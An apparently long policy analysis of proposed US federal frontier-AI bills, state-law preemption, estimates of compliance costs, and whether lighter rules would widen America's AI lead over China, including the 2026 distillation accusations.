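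The draft kept the 10^26 trigger and, like the state laws, put the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and submit to audits, which would take place twice a year according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft also protected whistleblowers and would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law.

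In return, states would lose the power to regulate model development for three years. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. Carson called the trade a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

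Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but he believed its preemption would make it do more harm than good. He wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it.

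Its duties come in three tiers, based on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent | Follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
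| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The spending test narrows a gap found in both the June draft and the state laws. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a blog post, had pointed out that Safe Superintelligence could have avoided the draft's heavier duties because it had no sales. The new test covers companies with modest revenue and very large budgets, but a company must meet both conditions, so one with no revenue would still owe only the basic duties.

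The bill defines serious incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report the theft of parameters, tampering with them, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to tell officials about planned training runs, as Biden's order did.

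Unlike the auditor in Illinois, the licensed verifier could conclude that a developer's own framework was too weak. Its standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster:

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

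The benefits are twice the expected harm, so the model would pass. Many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of a disaster on that scale, whatever the benefits. Both estimates would also be rough, and the developer would have a strong incentive to make them optimistic.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considered the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks. He liked the licensed verifiers because they can adapt as models and safety methods change, whereas detailed technical rules in a law would soon be out of date. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argued instead that the government should do the verification first and hand it over gradually, because no private industry can do it yet.

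ARI has the better argument for the next few years, particularly if the aim is national security. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill partly offsets this by putting the verifier's licence at risk if it approves a model whose precautions turn out to be inadequate, but that penalty comes after the mistake. The government can also more easily use classified knowledge of what foreign spies are trying to steal.

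A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing and in court, but violating it could cost $10 million a day.

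This power would also limit the executive branch, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A company would therefore know which rules applied and how to appeal.

### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

In September 2026 Reuters reported that senators were negotiating their own bill. The senators wanted to give developers a duty of care, which would require them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would apply to the most capable models and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether they would use a compute trigger to identify these models.

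The negotiators were Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had earlier argued for light regulation, but he now said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats. Leading Republicans were at least considering a power to block releases, which goes further than anything in SB 53.

On 19 November three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It was at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act had reached in July.

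### Why Congress has passed none of them

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Above 10^26 operations, plus a test of the model's purpose | Test before release; meet security standards; obey a ban on release | Expired in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing before release | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
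| Great American AI Act | Above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework; submit to audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Report incidents; submit to audits and verification; obey emergency orders | In two House committees since July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Design models to prevent catastrophes; obey a ban on release | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

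The two older bills failed for ordinary reasons. One was introduced at the very end of a Congress, and the other had to get through a committee whose chairman favoured light regulation, at a time when the White House was trying to remove AI rules.

The 2026 proposals had more support, but they combined federal duties with limits on state law. The bargain makes sense because companies and many Republicans want preemption badly enough to accept some duties in exchange. It also adds opponents, because many Democrats and some conservatives objected to losing state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

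The FRONTIER Act narrowed the limit on state law but did not satisfy these critics. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", Trahan's summary named the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably have survived, since they fall outside those three areas.

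Supporters of regulation also disagreed about how much was enough. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The industry's position has moved a long way in three years. In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

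Senators disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Time was also short, and Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on protecting children online.

### What changes in January 2027

Every bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House where Democrats hold the majority, chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Trahan had prepared for this by changing the FRONTIER Act's limit on state law to floor preemption, under which states can be stricter than the federal government but not more lenient.

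The change would raise standards in some states without lowering them in others. California usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and the federal limit of 72 hours would replace that. California would also gain a yearly audit, and Illinois could keep its own audit if it was at least as strict.

Other comparisons would be harder. New York has the same 72-hour deadline as the FRONTIER Act but defines an incident more narrowly. Its attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal fine is up to $1 million per day. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". Trahan has not published the full text, so it is unclear whether a court would compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

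Floor preemption removes the main Democratic objection, but also much of what the industry stood to gain. Developers would have a common minimum standard, but any state could still add requirements. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, the trade group that wants a single AI rulebook, was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office published in July. The new version gives CCIA less reason to support the bill.

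House Democrats also cannot pass a law alone. A bill would need support from both parties in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The revised FRONTIER Act conflicts with his March framework by leaving stricter state laws in force and giving a new Commerce Department official the power to write rules. Trump might accept the new official in exchange for broader preemption, as the Senate negotiators seemed to hope, but House Democrats would then have to give up what Trahan had just offered them.

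## Do the duties cost enough to slow developers?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act assumed that the largest developers could take on audits and incident reports without falling behind their rivals, while opponents of compute triggers assume they could not. The published estimates are rough, but they all put the expense at a small sum for a company that can train a model with 10^26 operations. The time compliance takes is much less certain, and a month's delay could hurt a developer more than a large legal bill.

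### The developers above each threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list runs to about mid-2025 and includes 12 developers. OpenAI has eight models on it, Google six and Anthropic five. Seven of the developers are American and three are Chinese. The other two are the Saudi oil company Aramco and Mistral, the only European developer on the list.

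Epoch estimated that only two of these models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at about 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25.

Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move Claude Opus 4 below 10^26 or GPT-4.5 above it. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but might be above it.

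No public count for the end of 2025 appears to exist, so the later numbers are forecasts. In a separate study, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

The number of models can overstate the burden on developers. The think tank interface contrasted the roughly 33 models above the EU threshold with the 5 to 15 companies that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice was meant to cover, but those models came from 12 developers, which is within that range. A developer writes one safety framework for all its models, although it has to test and report on each of them. As the number of models rises, most of the extra work therefore falls on companies that release many large models,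 and they can best afford it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on rented chips that cost $2 an hour. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

This is about twice Heim and Koessler's estimate, because they assumed that each chip would get through more work in an hour. Now suppose the developer employs 20 people full time on compliance at $300,000 each. They cost $6 million a year, or about 4 percent of the price of the run. The share changes a great deal with the size of the run and the team:

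| Training run | Cost of chips | Team of 20 ($6 million) | Team of 5 ($1.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | 43% | 11% |
| 10^26 operations | $139 million | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 10^27 operations | $1.39 billion | 0.43% | 0.11% |

These shares overstate the burden on leading developers, because the final training run is only part of their spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $6 million in about 80 minutes.

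The top row is more worrying. For a newcomer that has just crossed the European threshold, even a small team would cost 11 percent as much as the training run, and EU law has no revenue test that would exempt such a company. Europe's only entrant, Mistral, started at roughly this point, since Epoch puts its first model on the list at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws would burden a company like this much less because they have a higher threshold and a revenue test.

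The gap between newcomers and leaders is also likely to grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on how far countries can build their own frontier AI, cites research by Epoch that the cost of the largest training runs has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Meanwhile, catching up with older models keeps getting cheaper. By 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a 2023 model that had cost tens of millions to train. If the cost of a run of 10^25 operations falls to $7 million, the team of five will cost 21 percent of that amount, but only a tiny fraction of the cost of the leader's run.

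### What the published estimates count

Twenty people may be far more than the duties require. The most detailed estimate for the EU's model rules comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, costed a draft by the European Parliament that it considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed San Francisco salaries and counted only work that developers were not already doing. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it arrived at about €1.4 million:

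- €640,000 for five extra staff to test the model for a little over five months
- €410,000 for outside evaluators and the employees who support them
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

The Future Society put this cost at 0.07 percent of the investment in the model, rising to 1.34 percent for a model of 10^24 operations. Those percentages are too low for most purposes, because it divided the compliance cost by the full price of buying the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. €1.4 million is about 1 percent of the $139 million rental cost above, treating a euro as roughly a dollar.

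The Future Society also had an interest in the result, since it published the analysis just before the final negotiations on the AI Act and used it to argue for stricter rules. The estimate could not include the cost of following the Code of Practice, which appeared 19 months later and added detail on security and incident reporting. Even so, the actual cost would have to be four times the estimate to match that of the $6 million team.

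The available estimate for New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic, Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. Rinehart thought the wide range showed how unpredictable the law could be.

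If an employee costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, the highest of those figures comes to about $420,000, or 0.3 percent of the $139 million run. The team of 20 in the worked example would work 14 times as many hours. Asking language models for estimates is a weak method, since they have no records of how many hours compliance took and may simply repeat estimates from their training data. Rinehart also used an early version of the bill that included outside audits. The final law is closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so complying with it probably costs less.

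Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature covered costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. New York's estimate for its RAISE Act is the nearest substitute, because the two laws cover the same developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Biden's Commerce Department estimated that the reports it wanted would take 5,000 hours a year, or 333 for each of 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all called this much too low. Even the highest figure Rinehart quotes, an estimate of $815,500 a year per company by the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, is only 0.6 percent of the cost of the $139 million training run.

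Official estimates of paperwork are not always reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which GAO, the congressional auditor, examined 200 such estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But even if the estimates for these duties were several times too low, the salaries and fees would not slow a frontier developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

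### The 17 percent that belongs to other rules

Much larger cost estimates circulate in the European debate, but most of them don't concern frontier models. In late 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the think tank CEPS and two partners studied the Act's likely costs for the Commission's impact assessment. They estimated that compliance could raise the cost of a high-risk system, such as software that decides who gets into a university, by up to 17 percent. Mueller (2021) then claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

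CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its work, probably by multiplying 17 percent by an upper estimate of all investment in AI. CEPS expected only about 10 percent of AI systems to be high-risk, and correcting for that alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17 percent also assumed a company that met none of the requirements beforehand, although any competent developer already meets some of them, such as making the system accurate.

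Mueller also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thought this came from adding €330,000, its highest figure for setting up a quality management system, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A company that already had such a system would not pay the €330,000.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no compute trigger and no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added both later, so neither the €400,000 figure nor the 17 percent figure can measure what those duties cost. Yet *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applied the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models", and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gave the 17 percent as a possible share of the cost of an AI system without mentioning the high-risk category.

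The trade group DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That figure also covers the whole Act, so it can't be used to estimate the burden on a dozen model developers.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save companies between €297 million and €433 million a year. The largest item was about €223 million from dropping the requirement to train staff, on the assumption that 222,750 companies would each save €1,000. Delaying the high-risk rules until standards were ready would save another €68 million to €204 million. The document listed no savings from the duties of model developers, because the Commission did not propose to reduce them.

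### Products that reached Europe late

A developer can hire more lawyers, but it cannot buy back time. The Future Society's assumptions show why this might matter. It expected an outside evaluation of a model at 10^26 to take three months, and it gave such a model a 90 percent chance of failing and needing a second one:

1.9 evaluations × 3 months = 5.7 months

The Future Society counted the wages for those months but not the cost of waiting. If evaluators could start only after training had finished, the delay would be nearly six months, which would be a serious handicap. It would be much shorter if they could test early versions during training. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, not on records of how long evaluations take.

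Even a short delay could cost more than the compliance staff. Anthropic spends about $770 million a week on compute and infrastructure, so leaving 1 percent of that capacity idle for a week would waste $7.7 million.

Companies have withheld or delayed many AI products in Europe, but they have mostly blamed other laws. Euronews reported in October 2024 that Meta was not bringing an upgrade of its Llama models to Europe because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Apple held back Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their products to competitors. The features reached American users in October 2024 and Europeans in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. In 2026 Apple withheld a more advanced version of its assistant, Siri, and cited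 the same law.

Apple has an interest in this explanation, since it is campaigning against the DMA. Apple (2025) said the law required it to share some features with other companies before offering them to its own users. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) thought the link between the first delay and the DMA was unclear.

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists more cases. Meta's chatbots took 18 months longer to reach the EU than the United States, Google's AI summaries of search results took nine months longer, and Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. But the duties above 10^25 FLOP did not begin until August 2025, months after the article appeared, so they cannot have applied directly to any of these products. In addition, the only Llama 4 model on Epoch's list is Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

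A company might still hold a product back because of a law it expects. In October 2024 OpenAI launched a voice mode for ChatGPT in Britain but not in the EU. Britain kept rules close to the GDPR after leaving the EU, so data protection does not explain the difference well. Worry about the AI Act might have contributed, but a general fear of breaking some European rule would explain the delay equally well. One policy expert told Euronews that this general fear was the main cause of such delays.

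A later study also found that data protection rules had slowed the release of language models in Europe, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). European regulation as a whole has therefore probably delayed some AI products, as its critics claim. But the evidence does not support attributing those delays to a compute trigger, and removing the trigger would not have brought Apple's or Meta's products to Europe sooner.

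### The $600 billion claim

CCIA, the trade group that wants a single AI rulebook, published the largest estimate in the American debate. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claimed that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. CFO Dive noted that the group lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

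About $39 billion of the total is cheaper procurement. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that the government would spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over ten years. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption would raise the use of AI by 20 percent:

0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started with a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. The federal government collects roughly 17.3 percent of GDP in tax, so he applied that rate to a gain that grows each year and added up the revenue.

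The arithmetic is right, but Penn Wharton was projecting the effect of AI, not of preemption. By crediting preemption with the whole gain, Wagener in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to GDP as long as state laws remained. This also contradicts the procurement estimate, in which preemption raises the use of AI by only a fifth. If Penn Wharton's gain would happen anyway and preemption added 20 percent to it, the extra revenue would be much smaller:

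0.20 × $561 billion ≈ $112 billion

That is still a guess, because Wagener gave no evidence for the 20 percent. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. In the later estimate, the procurement savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The figures changed mainly because Wagener chose different forecasts of AI's effect on the economy.

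Even a sound version of this estimate would reveal little about frontier rules, because Wagener's argument concerns all state AI laws. When Wagener published the larger figure that November, SB 53 was the only signed state law with a compute trigger, and it had not yet taken effect.

### How to measure the effect

To find out whether the duties slow developers, a regulator would first need to know how much work they add. Many developers tested their models and published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so their total spending on safety would overstate the cost of regulation. The useful figure is the staff time and outside fees a developer would save if the law were repealed but the developer kept its own safety practices.

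The regulator would also need to know when each model's training ended, when the required tests started and finished, and when the model went on sale in each market. The European AI Office could request some of this information from developers. Comparing European and American release dates alone would miss cases where a developer delayed a model everywhere to meet a European requirement.

Developers' choices of training compute could provide another clue. If the duties were very burdensome, many companies would stop just short of the threshold. Epoch's list has six models just over it, at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so some developers were willing to cross it, although several did so before the duties existed. A proper check would need the developers' own compute figures, since Epoch's estimates are too imprecise to separate models just below the threshold from those just above it.

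Timing makes the comparison harder. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, so there are only four months of evidence on how they behave when they can be fined. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the leading developers have greatly increased their spending on chips since then, which would hide a small slowdown. With only about a dozen developers, only a large effect would probably be detectable, even with complete records.

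## Would lighter rules widen the lead over China?

The duties on frontier developers cost the largest companies little money but might slow their work. A delay matters to the race only if it changes the gap between American and Chinese developers, which most estimates from 2026 put at between three and nine months. The gap depends on much besides regulation, including chips, money and how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

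### The gap in capability

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure China's lag on a given day, its researchers take the best Chinese model released by then and calculate how long ago the best American model scored no higher. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

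CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, used a method from school examinations. It treated 35 models as students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as exam questions, then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On the scale CAISI used to report the results, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of about 12:

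3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro was only two months behind according to the results DeepSeek chose to publish.

CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which are harder to train for. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro tied at 96 percent on a mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

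In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the American lead from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. But the news site The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that K3 was well below the latest American models at carrying out cyberattacks.

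Other measurements also show that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between China and America, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

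Gaps in percent are harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026), while Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that the gap ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric. A small difference in average scores can also hide a long delay if most of the tests are ones that every good model passes.

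The latest estimate, by contrast, is that the gap may widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that it could grow to nine months as the United States tightened chip controls and cracked down on distillation. All these comparisons cover only released models, so the true lead may be longer if American companies are holding back better ones.

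### The gap in training compute

Chinese developers are much further behind in training compute than in capability. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five models from the second half of 2025. Epoch labels the three largest figures speculative.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
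| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek, China | 3.8 × 10^24 | 144.7 |

If these figures are roughly right, xAI used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot, and its model scored about two points higher. OpenAI used about 16 times as much as Moonshot, and its model scored five points higher. Chinese developers therefore made up for most of their hardware disadvantage in other ways, which are disputed.

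### Chips, money, energy and people

American export controls are the main reason for the difference in compute. Bloomberg Intelligence thought that plentiful Nvidia chips let American companies pursue the highest possible performance, while Chinese companies economised and accepted slightly weaker models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts attributed China's progress partly to this efficiency and partly to copying. CAISI's tests support the efficiency claim, since V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

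The United States also has more money. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, and American developers produced 50 leading models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's index. China has the advantage in energy, because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It also has plenty of researchers, and its share of top AI papers was 41 percent, according to the same summary.

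Open-weight releases help both countries. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers had started to base products on Chinese open models.

A compute trigger has little effect on these factors. Repealing California's disclosure law, for example, would not give American companies more electricity or reduce the number of engineers at Chinese companies.

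### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation transfers particular skills cheaply, but not everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs advanced chips. The researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

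On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid their requests behind "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

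The dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled about 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot have contributed to the R1 that alarmed Washington. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to have contributed.

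They also wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so the data could have shaped only the last stage of training. The Decoder thought K3's weak cyber results supported the distillation charge. The results are consistent with distillation, since a distilled model would be best at the tasks its developer had chosen to copy, but a company that cared more about websites than hacking would get the same pattern.

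China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July, when they told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

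The important dispute for regulation is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among others such as engineering, algorithms and data. The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common in China, but they don't show that it is decisive. Its effect will be easier to judge if American companies manage to block it, because the gap should then widen.

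### The rules Chinese developers face at home

Chinese developers face rules that are in some ways stricter than any compute-triggered law in America. Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, they need the regulator's approval before launch. The service must also uphold "core socialist values".

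A technical standard from 2024 describes the content review. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a mark hidden in the file's data.

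None of these rules uses a compute threshold, although an early draft of a general AI law did list training compute among its criteria. The duties depend on whether the public can use a service and whether it might sway public opinion. A small chatbot can therefore need approval, while a huge model that a company trains for its own research does not.

Chinese developers thus narrowed the gap while facing a pre-release review that California, New York and Illinois do not require. This is good evidence that a country can require such a review and still catch up. The review may still have slowed them, though, and checking a chatbot's answers about politics, as China does, is probably quicker than checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

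### Foreign triggers that apply to Chinese developers

By Epoch's estimate, Qwen3-Max exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so Alibaba would have the same kind of duties as OpenAI if it offered the model in the EU. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp are below the threshold, so their developers would have those duties only if the Commission designated the models.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois don't exempt foreign companies either, but they only cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Of the five models in the table, only Grok 4 is above that. These laws therefore apply almost entirely to American companies for now. If Chinese companies crossed the threshold, Alibaba would easily count as a large developer under the revenue tests, while a younger company like Moonshot might not.

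### What a month's delay would do to the lead

A lead of a few months makes small delays important. If the American lead is four months, a rule that holds up every release by one month removes a quarter of it. A rule that slows research is worse, because its effect accumulates. Developers who progress 5 percent more slowly for two years end up more than a month behind where they would have been:

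0.05 × 24 months = 1.2 months

This is the most serious argument against frontier duties, and it holds even if complying with them costs little. It applies especially to cyber defence, where the first country to get a better model can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker has a similar one.

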